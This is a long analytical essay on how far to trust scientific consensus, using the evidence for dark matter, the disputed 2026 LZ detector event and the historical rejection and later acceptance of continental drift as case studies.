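| Cluster masses | X-rays from hot gas | The gas is neither collapsing nor escaping |
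| Bullet Cluster | Distorted images of galaxies behind it | How gas and galaxies behave in a collision |
| Microwave peaks | Small temperature differences across the sky | Sound waves in the early universe |
| Light elements | Deuterium in distant gas | The rates of nuclear reactions |
| Growth of galaxies | Maps of galaxies and the early universe | How fast the universe expanded |

The different kinds of evidence for dark matter have largely separate sources of error, and in this respect they are about as independent as any in science. A fault in an X-ray telescope couldn't affect the measurements of deuterium, and a mistake about the masses of stars would hardly change the peaks in the cosmic microwave background.

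But all these arguments assume general relativity, or Newton's law as an approximation to it. Rotation curves, cluster masses and the Bullet Cluster all show that visible matter can't supply enough gravity under the accepted law. Someone who doubts that law can reasonably count them as one piece of evidence rather than three, much as a listener should discount agreement among experts who all used the same source.

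Precise tests of general relativity in the solar system don't settle the matter, because the Sun's pull on the Earth is about 50 million times a₀, and at that strength MOND and Newton's law should almost agree. The tests still restrict MOND. Zhang and colleagues note that the formula they use for the change from strong to weak gravity runs into serious trouble in the solar system. There are also theoretical objections. Burgess (2009) argues in *Effective Theories and Modifications of Gravity* that it is very hard to change gravity over long distances without breaking basic principles, such as the requirement that the theory be stable.

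The better reply to doubters is that separate methods give about the same amounts of matter. Deuterium in distant gas and the peaks in the cosmic microwave background give about the same density of ordinary matter. The peaks also imply that ordinary matter is about a sixth of all matter, and its share in some of the richest galaxy clusters is close to that. If dark matter were only an artefact of using the wrong law of gravity, there would be no obvious reason for sound waves in the early universe and hot gas in today's clusters to imply similar amounts of it.

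A similar argument supports MOND, because one value of a₀ works for many kinds of galaxy and dark matter doesn't obviously explain why. But MOND works this well only in galaxies. To explain clusters and the microwave background, it needs extra matter or extra fields, while dark matter models don't need such additions. The case for dark matter is therefore much stronger than the case for MOND as a complete replacement, though a theory that acts like MOND in galaxies and like dark matter everywhere else is still possible.

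## Dark matter: how sure physicists are and what caution should mean

People who say physicists are sure about dark matter may mean any of three claims. The weakest is that visible matter, under the accepted law of gravity, can't account for the motions astronomers observe. A stronger claim is that a large amount of unseen matter exists. The strongest is that this matter consists of one particular kind of particle.

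| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible matter and the accepted law of gravity are not enough | Rotation curves, galaxy clusters, bent light | Many unrelated instruments would have to err in the same direction |
| Unseen matter exists, about five times as much as ordinary matter | Separate methods give similar amounts | General relativity might fail where gravity is very weak |
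| The unseen matter is a particular particle | Theories in particle physics that predict one | Another candidate might be the right one |

Each claim implies the one above it, so nobody should be surer of a lower row than of a higher one. A cosmologist might reasonably be 99.9% sure that visible matter isn't enough, 95% sure that dark matter exists and 25% sure that it is made of her favourite particle. These figures are invented, but a steep drop at the last step seems right, because the evidence for dark matter comes from its gravity, which depends on how much matter there is and hardly at all on what it is made of. According to a post from the Rotman Institute, a Canadian centre for philosophy of science, most of what physicists know about dark matter is what it is not. For example, it has no electric charge and doesn't belong to the standard model of particle physics.

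Supporters of MOND accept that visible matter and the accepted law of gravity are not enough to explain the observations, since that failure is the reason for their theory. Case Western Reserve University's *Astronomy's Stacy McGaugh discusses mass discrepancies in galaxies* (2026) summarises McGaugh's view that the missing mass is missing only if our present theory of gravity is complete. He and the majority therefore disagree about the middle row of the table, and neither side knows what belongs in the last row.

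### Two surveys of physicists

Two surveys asked for the most likely explanation of the effects that physicists usually attribute to dark matter. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) collected forms in August 2024 from 85 of the 151 people registered for a conference on black holes, and its dark matter results count the 70 who gave a single answer. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) received 1,675 responses between July and September 2025 from members of the American Physical Society and readers of its *Physics Magazine*.

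| Most likely explanation | Copenhagen, 2024 | Big Mysteries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of dark matter, including hybrids | 64% | 53.4% |
| Modified gravity (MOND in the 2025 survey) | 1% | 11.5% |
| An effect of quantum gravity | 4% | 10.1% |
| Other or no opinion | 30% | 25% |

The 53.4% share is a poor measure of how many specialists believe in dark matter, because the question combined whether dark matter exists with what it is. Respondents had to pick one answer from a list that included particular kinds of dark matter, MOND and quantum gravity. A cosmologist who was certain that dark matter exists but had no idea what it was had no obvious option, and may have chosen "no opinion". Among people who picked one of the listed explanations, dark matter's share was 71% in the larger survey and 92% in Copenhagen. Those figures are probably too high, because some people who answered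 "other" favored a rival explanation. One thought the answer was ordinary matter that astronomers had missed or miscounted.

The most popular answer in both surveys was a hybrid of several explanations. Afshordi and colleagues count it as dark matter, while Chen and colleagues note that a hybrid could include some change to gravity. In the Copenhagen list, every option above the hybrid except modified gravity was a kind of dark matter, so any mixture of those options had to include some dark matter. It is therefore fair to count hybrids as votes for unseen matter, but not as votes for leaving the theory of gravity unchanged. Hybrids made up 22 of the 45 dark matter answers in Copenhagen.

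The gap between the surveys probably also reflects who answered. If 11.5% of the people in Copenhagen had favoured modified gravity, a sample of 70 would have included at most one such person only about one time in 500. The larger survey was open to anyone who came across it online, and people with unusual views may have been keener to fill it in. The Copenhagen group leaned towards primordial black holes, which would have formed soon after the Big Bang. Twelve people chose them, while only 11 chose either of the two leading kinds of particle. Chen and colleagues suspect this was partly because the survey was held at a black hole conference.

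Neither group consists of dark matter specialists, so neither survey can show whether the claim meets Vickers's standard, under which 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as fact. The evidence about specialists relies more on impressions. The philosophers De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) write that most cosmologists have stayed sceptical of MOND while a small group defends it, and Cooper writes in *MOND versus dark matter* that the vast majority of astronomers support dark matter. They are probably right, but neither source gives a count. A better survey would ask cosmologists how likely dark matter is to exist and, separately, how likely each candidate is.

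Afshordi (2026), who helped run both surveys, concludes from the larger one in *Do Physicists Have Faith?* that physicists are more divided than public talk of consensus suggests. Answers to different questions also tended to go together. For example, respondents who preferred modified gravity to dark matter also tended to prefer it as an explanation of the universe's accelerating expansion. In Afshordi's account, the astrophysicist Brian Keating called such clusters "intellectual denominations", held together partly by prestige and loyalty where data are scarce. Phil Halper, a co-author of both surveys, replied that the answers show that views cluster but not why. The astrophysicist Adam Frank thought the worry applied to a small part of physics, and counted cosmology among the fields that new data constrain.

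Halper's reply seems right for dark matter. Someone who thinks the law of gravity fails in galaxies has good reason to suspect that it fails elsewhere, so linked answers can come from ordinary logic. Afshordi's test is whether evidence has brought together people who started from different beliefs, and he thinks it has done so for the hot, dense early universe. By that test, cosmologists seem to have come close to agreeing that dark matter exists, but they are nowhere near agreeing on what it is.

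Afshordi also worries that physicists harm their careers by challenging fashionable ideas. Halper answered that the rebels the two had interviewed for a book were publishing papers and held good academic jobs, but Afshordi wondered whether they had only interviewed those whose careers had survived. McGaugh, who dissents on dark matter, directs the astronomy programme at his university. One career doesn't settle the argument, but it shows that physicists can dissent openly about dark matter, which makes the majority's agreement a little more trustworthy.

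### Forty years without a particle

To learn what dark matter is, physicists have to detect it by some means other than its gravity. Their favourite candidate has long been the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, which would very occasionally collide with an atomic nucleus. The LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) experiment looks for these collisions in a tank of ten tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. A particle that hits a xenon atom produces a flash of light and knocks some electrons loose. An electric field pulls the electrons to the top of the tank, where they cause a second flash. Ordinary radioactivity mostly hits the atom's electrons rather than its nucleus, which usually makes the second flash brighter, so comparing the two flashes helps the team tell dark matter from background.

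LZ (2025) traces the history of WIMP searches back to 1986, and none of them has established a detection. The most recent search for light particles, reported in *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (2026), covered two years of LZ data. It found no sign of dark matter particles between about three and nine times the mass of a proton, but it did find neutrinos from the Sun, in about the expected number. These neutrinos nudge xenon nuclei much as light dark matter particles would, so LZ would probably have noticed such particles if they had been common enough.

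Suppose a physicist is 95% sure that dark matter exists and thinks it is equally likely to be WIMPs or something else. A search that would have detected 80% of the kinds of WIMP she had in mind then finds nothing.

| Possibility | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter is WIMPs | 47.5% | 15% |
| Dark matter is something else | 47.5% | 77% |
| There is no dark matter | 5% | 8% |

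After the empty search, her confidence in WIMPs should collapse, while her confidence in dark matter should fall only from 95% to 92%. If she had started out believing that dark matter had to be WIMPs, the same search should have cut her confidence in dark matter to 79%. So the critics have a point against anyone who once treated the two claims as one. Howlett (2026), in *What if we never find dark matter?*, asks whether the hunt could be the biggest wild goose chase in scientific history. Even if the hunt for WIMPs turns out to be one, the gravitational evidence for dark matter would be unchanged.

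### One event in June 2023

On 1 September 2026, Sam Eriksen of the University of Bristol told a conference in Japan that LZ had recorded an odd event. The team had already searched 220 days of data, from March 2023 to April 2024, for the low-energy recoils that the simplest WIMPs would cause, and then searched the same data for higher-energy ones. According to LZ (2026), the team found one event that looked like a xenon nucleus recoiling with an energy of 248 keV (thousand electronvolts), in a range where it expected almost no background.

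The energy is a puzzle for the WIMP explanation too. Scientific American reports that the collision fitted most of the team's expectations of a WIMP but was far too violent. Simple WIMPs should cause many weak recoils for every strong one, and LZ hasn't seen the weak ones. "Inelastic" dark matter, whose particles turn into slightly heavier ones when they hit a nucleus, could explain their absence, because only an energetic collision can supply the extra mass. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026) explores this idea. It also notes that the event, recorded on 16 June 2023, lies 6.7 sigma from the typical hit on an electron and only 1.5 sigma from the typical hit on a nucleus.

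Those figures describe where one event falls, not how strong the evidence for dark matter is. The team compared its data with many models of dark matter, and the best-fitting one beat the background-only explanation by 3.4 sigma. Testing many models makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance. After allowing for that, the team put the result at 2.6 sigma, well short of the five sigma that particle physicists require to claim a discovery.

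Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) explained 2.6 sigma to the public as a roughly 0.5% chance that known backgrounds could explain the event. That misstates the probability, which is the chance that background alone would produce a result at least this striking. The chance that the event is background also depends on how plausible a signal was beforehand, just as the chance that a positive mammogram means cancer depends on how common cancer is.

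Suppose that ten of 1,000 experiments like this one are exposed to a real signal, and that half of those ten see a striking event. About five of the other 990 would also see one by chance, at 0.5% each, so half of all the striking events would be background. If only one experiment in 1,000 were exposed to a real signal, about ten in every eleven striking events would be background. The second case seems closer to the truth, because decades of searches have found nothing and the simplest models don't predict an event at this energy. The cosmology blogger telescoper (2026), in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?*, compared the odds with the chance that a reader's birthday is 16 June, the date of the event, which is unlikely for any one reader but true of many people.

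The physicists were careful. "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter," said Rick Gaitskell, LZ's spokesperson, and he added that with only one event they didn't want to get ahead of themselves. McGaugh, in Triton Station's *You have one (1) dark matter particle detection* (2026), wrote that the team's press release claimed to have detected one WIMP. That description is unfair given Gaitskell's statement.

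By 21 October, seven weeks after the announcement, theorists had written more than a hundred papers on what might have caused the event. The reference lists of *The LUX-ZEPLIN Event as Hyperfine Spectroscopy of Composite Dark Matter* (2026) and *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) include papers on extra dimensions, dark matter sped up by cosmic rays, and disappearing neutrons. One event isn't enough to distinguish between so many explanations, and a model built to fit the event gains almost no support from fitting it. The papers are still useful if they predict what else LZ or another detector should see. Judging by their titles, some propose such tests, for example by looking for dark matter that the Sun has captured.

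### Was it background after all?

LZ expected 0.0106 background events in the part of the data where the event appeared, or about one in every 94 runs of the same length. Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP (2026), in *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background*, examined how reliable this estimate is.

When ordinary radioactivity hits an electron with about the right energy, roughly 1,240 electrons should escape to make the second flash. In this event about 270 did. In LZ's computer model of the detector, a shortfall that large happens about once in eight million such hits. Nobody has measured the detector's behaviour for events nearly that rare, so the figure is extrapolated from common ones. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues constructed other distributions that matched the model's average, spread and lopsidedness exactly and agreed closely with it for common events.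 The chance of the rare shortfall varied among them by a factor of more than 100,000. A distribution that differed from LZ's by less than half a per cent in the common range would have roughly doubled the expected background.

The LZ team had mentioned a similar uncertainty for two rarer kinds of decay but left it out of its calculation. It also noted that no events fell between the odd one and the ordinary background, where a longer tail might have produced some. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculated that even their alternatives predict well under one event in that gap, so the lack of events there doesn't help rule out a longer tail.

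They don't claim that the event was background, and they warn that their range of distributions isn't an estimate of the real uncertainty. The event would still be surprising if the background were twice as large. But their criticism means the 2.6 sigma depends on a model whose most important part is untested. Bailey found that large errors are much more common in particle physics than the stated margins imply, which is another reason for doubt.

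More data should help settle the question, and SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) notes that the experiment is still running. If such events occur on average once in every 220 days of data, another 660 days should produce about three, with only about a 5% chance of none. A real signal could be rarer than that, since one event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but the longer the experiment runs without another event, the less likely dark matter becomes as the explanation.

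### The complaint that dark matter can fit anything

McGaugh's main argument for caution concerns galaxies more than detectors. In Triton Station's *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026), he writes that everything in galaxies happens as if MOND were the law of force. A good theory of dark matter should produce this behaviour naturally, and in his view none yet does. Many cosmologists expect more detailed simulations to produce it eventually, a hope McGaugh calls a chimera.

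In *CDM, what would Popper do?*, Jim Schombert (2026), an astronomer who has worked with McGaugh for decades, sees "red flags" in how cosmologists treat cold dark matter (CDM). He appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientists should expose their theories to refutation, and refers readers to the astrophysicist David Merritt for a fuller analysis. Merritt (2022) argues that a theory gains support only when it predicts a fact nobody knew and observers then confirm it. On this view, cosmologists who accept the standard model add dark matter whenever an observation doesn't fit, while MOND predicted what astronomers would find in galaxies.

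The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a successful bold prediction supports a theory. Suppose that a galaxy's rotation curve can have ten distinguishable shapes. MOND gives one of them an 80% chance, and a flexible dark matter model gives each 10%. If astronomers find the shape that MOND predicted, the odds shift eightfold in its favour. Three such results would shift the odds 512-fold if the galaxies were independent tests, but they may not be. If the same process ties the distribution of dark matter to that of visible matter in every galaxy, that one omission from the dark matter model would explain all three results, and they should count as little more than one.

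A theory that makes risky predictions should lose credibility when they fail. When MOND fell short in galaxy clusters, its supporters proposed unseen matter, the same move they object to in cosmologists. Duerr and Wolf criticise naive falsificationism, the rule that one failed prediction is enough to reject a theory, and MOND would have been among the first theories rejected under it. Dark matter's supporters correctly predicted the third peak in the cosmic microwave background, so their theory does more than fit results that were already known.

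De Baerdemaeker and Dawid examine two philosophical arguments for MOND. The first is that MOND has no real rival, because a theory as flexible as dark matter isn't properly testable. They reply that being hard to test doesn't make a theory less likely to be true, which seems correct. The second is that MOND has explained things it wasn't designed to explain. They reply that this argument fails because MOND has a known alternative, which seems too strong. A rival weakens the argument, but MOND's success still counts for something until the rival can explain the same things equally well.

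### Four things caution could mean

Calls for caution about dark matter are hard to assess because "caution" could mean that physicists should state less confidence, fund rival ideas, stop naming the particle, or suspend belief altogether.

Confidence between 90% and 99% that dark matter exists seems defensible, but calling its existence proven goes too far, because all the evidence assumes general relativity and the regularity in galaxies still lacks a good explanation. Going much lower would also be a mistake. A cosmologist who has grounds for 95% confidence but says 60% to seem modest misinforms her listeners, as does the forecaster who hedges about rain.

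A funding agency that gave MOND only a 5% chance of being right about gravity could still have good reason to give it a small grant. Few people work on MOND, and a version that predicted something new would be very important. One more analyst would make less difference to LZ, which already has about 250 scientists and engineers. The same reasoning favours spreading the search over several kinds of dark matter particle, which need different detectors. It doesn't imply that MOND deserves an equal share of the money or equal time in a television debate.

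The evidence best supports caution about which particle makes up dark matter. No candidate dominated either survey, and decades of searches have not found the most popular one. Experimenters still have to choose a candidate, because nobody can build a detector for an unspecified particle. Afshordi distinguishes a believer from an explorer, who spends years on a possibility while being clear about what would count against it. An explorer can spend a career looking for WIMPs while thinking them less likely than not.

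It is right to suspend belief about what dark matter is made of, but not about whether it exists. Anyone undecided about whether visible matter and the accepted law of gravity are enough would have to doubt the observations on which MOND itself depends. Giving dark matter even odds would mean giving little weight to the agreement between the microwave background, the deuterium in distant gas and the masses of clusters. A reader who finds McGaugh persuasive about galaxies has reason to be several percentage points less sure that dark matter exists. She would have reason to be undecided if someone completed a version of MOND that worked with relativity and it correctly predicted a measurement on the scale of clusters or larger, without extra matter or extra fields.

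## Continental drift: critics who were right

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when nearly all of them accepted it within a few years. People who reject a consensus today often cite Wegener because he was right when the specialists were wrong. The physicist Trefil points out that Wegener was a leading member of the German scientific establishment and that Germans debated his book widely, although people who cite him sometimes present him as a crank whom nobody would listen to.

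### What Wegener was trying to explain

Nineteenth-century geologists thought that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that mountains were wrinkles like those on a drying apple. In the European version of this theory, parts of the crust collapsed to form oceans, so land that once joined two continents could now lie under the sea. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes three discoveries that ruined the theory in the early twentieth century. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians would be hundreds of miles longer if flattened out, more than any plausible shrinkage could explain. Gravity measurements showed that the continents float on denser rock, a balance called isostasy, so a continent can't simply sink and become ocean floor. And radioactive elements in rocks give off heat, so the Earth need not be steadily cooling.

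Geologists could therefore no longer explain some well-known fossils. By the 1870s, geologists in Africa and India had found such similar plants and reptiles in the old rocks of Africa, India and Australia that they thought the three must once have been connected (O'Hara 2018, *Continental Drift*). Wegener agreed that they had been connected, but proposed that the continents had moved sideways, not that the land between them had sunk.

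In *The Continental Drift Controversy*, Frankel counts six major arguments in Wegener's 1912 case. Besides the fossils, Wegener pointed out that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together and that belts of folded rock on one side of the Atlantic match belts on the other. As a meteorologist, he was especially interested in past climates. About 280 million years ago, glaciers left traces across almost half the Earth, including what are now its hottest deserts. When Wegener put the southern continents back together, the traces clustered around the South Pole. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this impressed even his critics.

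### Why geologists rejected it

Wegener's weakest point was his explanation of what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the tides and the Earth's rotation. In 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak, and argued from earthquake waves that the rock below the crust was too stiff for continents to move through.

Jeffreys was right about Wegener's forces, but the British geologist Arthur Holmes soon proposed a better one. Holmes thought that radioactive heat kept the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating. Hot rock rose under the mid-ocean ridges and sank at the deep trenches, carrying the continents along. He answered the objection about stiffness by arguing that rock could be rigid during the seconds of an earthquake and still flow under pressure that lasted millions of years. Scandinavia's slow rise since its ice sheet melted was already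 evidence that deep rock can flow.

The usual explanation for why geologists rejected continental drift is that it lacked a mechanism, and Oreskes calls this explanation false. Her claim seems slightly too strong, because nobody at the time could test Holmes's idea that circulating rock moves the continents, which geologists now accept. But geologists had accepted ice ages without knowing what caused them, so the lack of an established cause can't be the whole reason they rejected drift.

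Wegener also made a serious measurement error. He compared the longitudes expeditions had recorded in Greenland over about a century, and calculated that it was moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year. The real figure is about two centimetres. The old longitudes were too inaccurate for the purpose, and his critics were right not to trust them.

Opposition was strongest in the United States, where geologists even called the theory "unscientific", while Europeans were more receptive, according to Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*. She gives three reasons for the American hostility:

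- American geologists believed that a good scientist should hold several hypotheses at once and weigh the evidence between them. Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support.
- American surveyors had predicted the strength of gravity across the country very precisely by assuming that the crust has the same depth everywhere and varies only in density. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places.
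- Geologists interpreted the past by what they could see in the present. For example, they took fossils of tropical kinds as evidence of a tropical climate. If continents had moved and changed the world's climates, such inferences became less safe.

Historians disagree about how much these principles mattered. The philosopher Ronald Giere studied the geologist Rollin Chamberlin, whose father had named the method of multiple hypotheses. In 1926 Chamberlin published eighteen objections to drift, and Giere concluded that he cared more about defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed than about following his father's method. Historians have often blamed the 1926 American symposium on drift for turning the country's geologists against Wegener, but *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that its role was smaller and that the papers against him were not strong enough to rule out every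 theory of moving continents. American opinion was not unanimous. The geologist Chester Longwell wrote in 1926 that the theory promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas" (quoted in Oreskes, *Plate tectonics*, 2011), and Reginald Daly at Harvard defended it outright.

In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, suggested another explanation of the fossils, that narrow land bridges like the Isthmus of Panama had risen between the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, and bridges of light continental rock should not have sunk into the denser rock below. American geologists widely accepted them anyway. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough survey of the evidence for drift, but it had little effect in North America, and in 1944 Willis called drift "a fairytale".

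### What an outsider should have believed in 1930

In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia tried to work out how much confidence the evidence justified. They started with a 5% chance that the continents had moved, because the idea was so speculative. Then they estimated how probable each piece of evidence would be if the continents had moved and if they hadn't.

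| Evidence | Probability if continents moved | Probability if they didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The ratios multiply to 81, so odds of 1 to 19 become 81 to 19, a probability of 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift in the 1930s was irrational, and that geologists should at least have pursued it.

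The result depends on treating fossils, climates and rocks as almost independent and giving each a ratio of nine. If each ratio were three, the final probability would be only 14%. Knowing that the theory turned out to be true also makes it easier to choose high ratios. On the other hand, the lack of direct evidence should have counted for little, because nobody in 1930 could have measured a movement of a few centimetres a year. But Fano and Macchia gave no separate weight to Jeffreys's argument about stiff rock, which deserved some, so these two faults may roughly cancel out.

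A reasonable outsider in 1930 could therefore have thought drift anything from unlikely to probable. She should have been more confident that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak and that Greenland wasn't moving as fast as he said. She should also have noticed that expert opinion differed between America and Europe. The rocks and fossils were the same for everyone, so the Americans' greater agreement with one another probably came partly from their training, and it deserved less trust than agreement among geologists from many countries.

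American geologists could reasonably think drift was probably wrong, and their main mistake was overconfidence. A geologist who gave the theory a 20% chance would have had good reason to keep looking for evidence, whereas Willis, who dismissed it as a fairytale, saw no reason to.

### How the field changed its mind

In the 1950s, physicists found a way to work out the latitude at which a rock had formed. As lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. Between them, the tangent of its tilt is twice the tangent of the latitude. If a lava in India, now about 20 degrees north of the equator, has a magnetic tilt of 49 degrees, pointing upwards as the field does in the southern hemisphere, then it cooled about 30 degrees south of the equator, because half the tangent of 49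 degrees is about 0.58, the tangent of 30 degrees.

Two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, found that many old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. At first most geophysicists preferred to think that the poles had moved. But if only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent should give the same position for the pole. By the late 1950s, evidence from India and Australia suggested that the positions differed.

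The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of circulating rock. He proposed that new ocean floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, spreads away on both sides and sinks back at the trenches. Another American, Robert Dietz, called this sea-floor spreading.

In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, two British geophysicists, saw how to test the idea that new sea floor forms at ridges and moves away on both sides. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and during a reversal a compass needle would have pointed south. If the idea is right, the floor should carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, in the same pattern on both sides. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, so if the floor moves away from the ridge at two centimetres a year, the central stripe should extend about 16 kilometres on each side. At four centimetres a year it should extend about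 31 kilometres, and the other stripes should be twice as wide too.

The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley independently had the same idea, but two journals turned down his paper. Testing it took little new work, because sea floor surveys funded by the US Navy had already produced a lot of magnetic data. By 1966 American and British scientists had found the predicted stripes. It's hard to see why a sea floor that had never moved would have a symmetrical pattern that matched the dates of magnetic reversals in lava on land.

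Earthquakes supplied evidence that didn't depend on magnetism. Mid-ocean ridges are broken into segments, with faults running sideways from the end of one segment to the start of the next. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson worked out that if new floor spreads from each segment, the rocks on either side of the fault between two segments must slide in the opposite direction to the one expected if the fault had pulled a single ridge apart. In 1967 the seismologist Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to show that the rocks slide in the direction Wilson predicted. In 1968 Sykes and his colleagues Bryan Isacks and Jack Oliver put together evidence that earthquakes as deep as 700 kilometres mark slabs of old ocean floor sinking beneath the trenches.

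In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, independently described the Earth's surface as rigid plates turning on a sphere. This theory, called plate tectonics, was the central theory of geology by the early 1970s. It differs from Wegener's theory in that the continents ride on plates 80 to 100 kilometres thick, which usually include ocean floor as well, rather than ploughing through the ocean floor.

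An outsider in 1967 had good reason to be nearly certain that the continents had moved. Suppose she had given drift a 10% chance in 1955, and thought that the magnetism of rocks on land, the magnetic stripes on the sea floor and the earthquakes were each five times more likely if the continents had moved. If these three pieces of evidence were independent, her confidence should have risen to 93%. If each were ten times more likely, it should have risen to 99%. Most geologists changed their minds at about the same time and for the same reasons.

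Oreskes adds that by the 1960s American geologists had loosened or dropped the principles that had turned them against Wegener, which made the new evidence easier to accept. That is probably true, but it doesn't seem enough to explain why they accepted drift within a few years. Much of the evidence came from instruments and surveys that hadn't existed in 1930.

### Ten mavericks

Wegener was a critic who was right, but he may not be typical. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them before they were proved right.

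| Scientist and idea | What Alexander found | Fits the story? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, charged atoms in solutions | His examiners had doubts, but leading chemists competed to work with him | No |
| Alfvén, electrically charged gas in space | Astronomers ignored his ideas for about thirty years | Yes |
| Baird, television | No sign of ridicule, and his audience seems to have been impressed | No |
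| Bakker, warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the idea from his professor, and it was popular within seven years | No |
| Bardeen and Brattain, transistor | Their boss stopped one of their projects, but nobody ridiculed them | No |
| Bretz, a giant flood in Washington State | Geologists scorned the idea for decades | Yes |
| Chandrasekhar, black holes | One famous astronomer attacked him, while other physicists quietly agreed with him | Half |
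| Chladni, meteorites from space | Scientists doubted him for a few years, and respected his other work | Half |
| Crick and Watson, DNA | Their superiors told them to stop because a rival team had priority | No |
| Doppler, the Doppler effect | No sign of opposition, and others soon confirmed the effect | No |

Only about a third of the ten fit the story. Most of the others had supporters from the start or faced only brief doubt. Alexander guesses that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. Wegener was unusual by that standard, because American geologists rejected drift for about forty years. But he also had respected allies, such as Daly, Holmes and du Toit.

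Ten names are a small sample, and Alexander relied partly on short online biographies. He also admits that his defence of consensus risks becoming impossible to disprove, since he can count every error that scientists later correct as a success. Still, most of the first ten were never rejected for long, even though the people who compiled the list were looking for rejected geniuses.

### The critics nobody remembers

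A list of vindicated critics misleads, as the example of Galileo does, because it leaves out the critics who were wrong. Suppose 1,000 people reject well-supported scientific claims and ten of them are right. Later generations remember those ten, plus ten of the wrong ones who were famous for something else. Half of the remembered critics were right, compared with 1% of all the critics.

Even great scientists can be wrong when they reject a consensus. Enfascination's *Never too smart to be very wrong* lists, among others, the statistician Ronald Fisher, who denied that smoking causes lung cancer, and the physicist Ernst Mach, who rejected atoms. Another collection, *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists*, covers only beliefs from 1900 onward that never caught on.

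Winning the argument doesn't prove that a critic was right. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics, and his view prevailed because the state supported it. In 1948 the government declared genetics a "bourgeois pseudoscience" and fired the geneticists, as Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* recounts. Wegener's supporters, by contrast, won because of evidence that their opponents could check.

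Supporters of rejected ideas often compare themselves to Galileo. *the galileo gambit 2017* (Respectful Insolence, 2017) describes this as a favourite tactic of people who promote alternative medicine. People use Wegener in the same way. In a 2004 lecture published by the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, the physicist Brian Josephson used him as an example of scientists dismissing a claim "despite the overwhelming evidence in its favour". The evidence in 1930 was good but not overwhelming. Scientists reject wrong ideas at least as often as right ones, so rejection can't make an idea more likely to be true.

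Lists of vindicated critics are also biased in the other direction, because they omit any critics who are right today but not yet vindicated. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, argues that scientists at first ridiculed many theories that are now accepted, and that this intolerance delayed important research. Her argument doesn't require most rejected theories to be true, just as a small grant for research on MOND can make sense even if MOND is probably wrong. Someone deciding what to believe now should still expect a critic of a well-tested claim to be wrong.

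### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. If he was right, a consensus might last for decades only because powerful people defend it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, and compared 3,076 of these scientists' narrow subfields with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

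After the deaths, papers by the scientists' former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with them rose by about 9%. Most of the increase came from scientists who were new to the subfield. They tended to study its central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and their work was unusually influential. The number of papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

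The dead scientists don't seem to have blocked these newcomers deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, and the increase was indeed larger in the subfields of the most eminent scientists. Outsiders also held back more when the dead scientist's collaborators were in a position to control grants.

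A lack of challengers is therefore weaker evidence for a view if one dominant scientist holds it. But the newcomers mostly built on existing work in their subfields rather than overturning it, so the study isn't evidence that false theories survive until their defenders die. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other sciences. They note that studies have found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) suggests that established scientists' position and influence often matter more than their age.

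Many geologists who had learned that continents stay in place accepted plate tectonics in mid-career, once they had seen the magnetic stripes and the earthquake results. Jeffreys still rejected it when he died in 1989, about twenty years after most of his colleagues had changed their minds.

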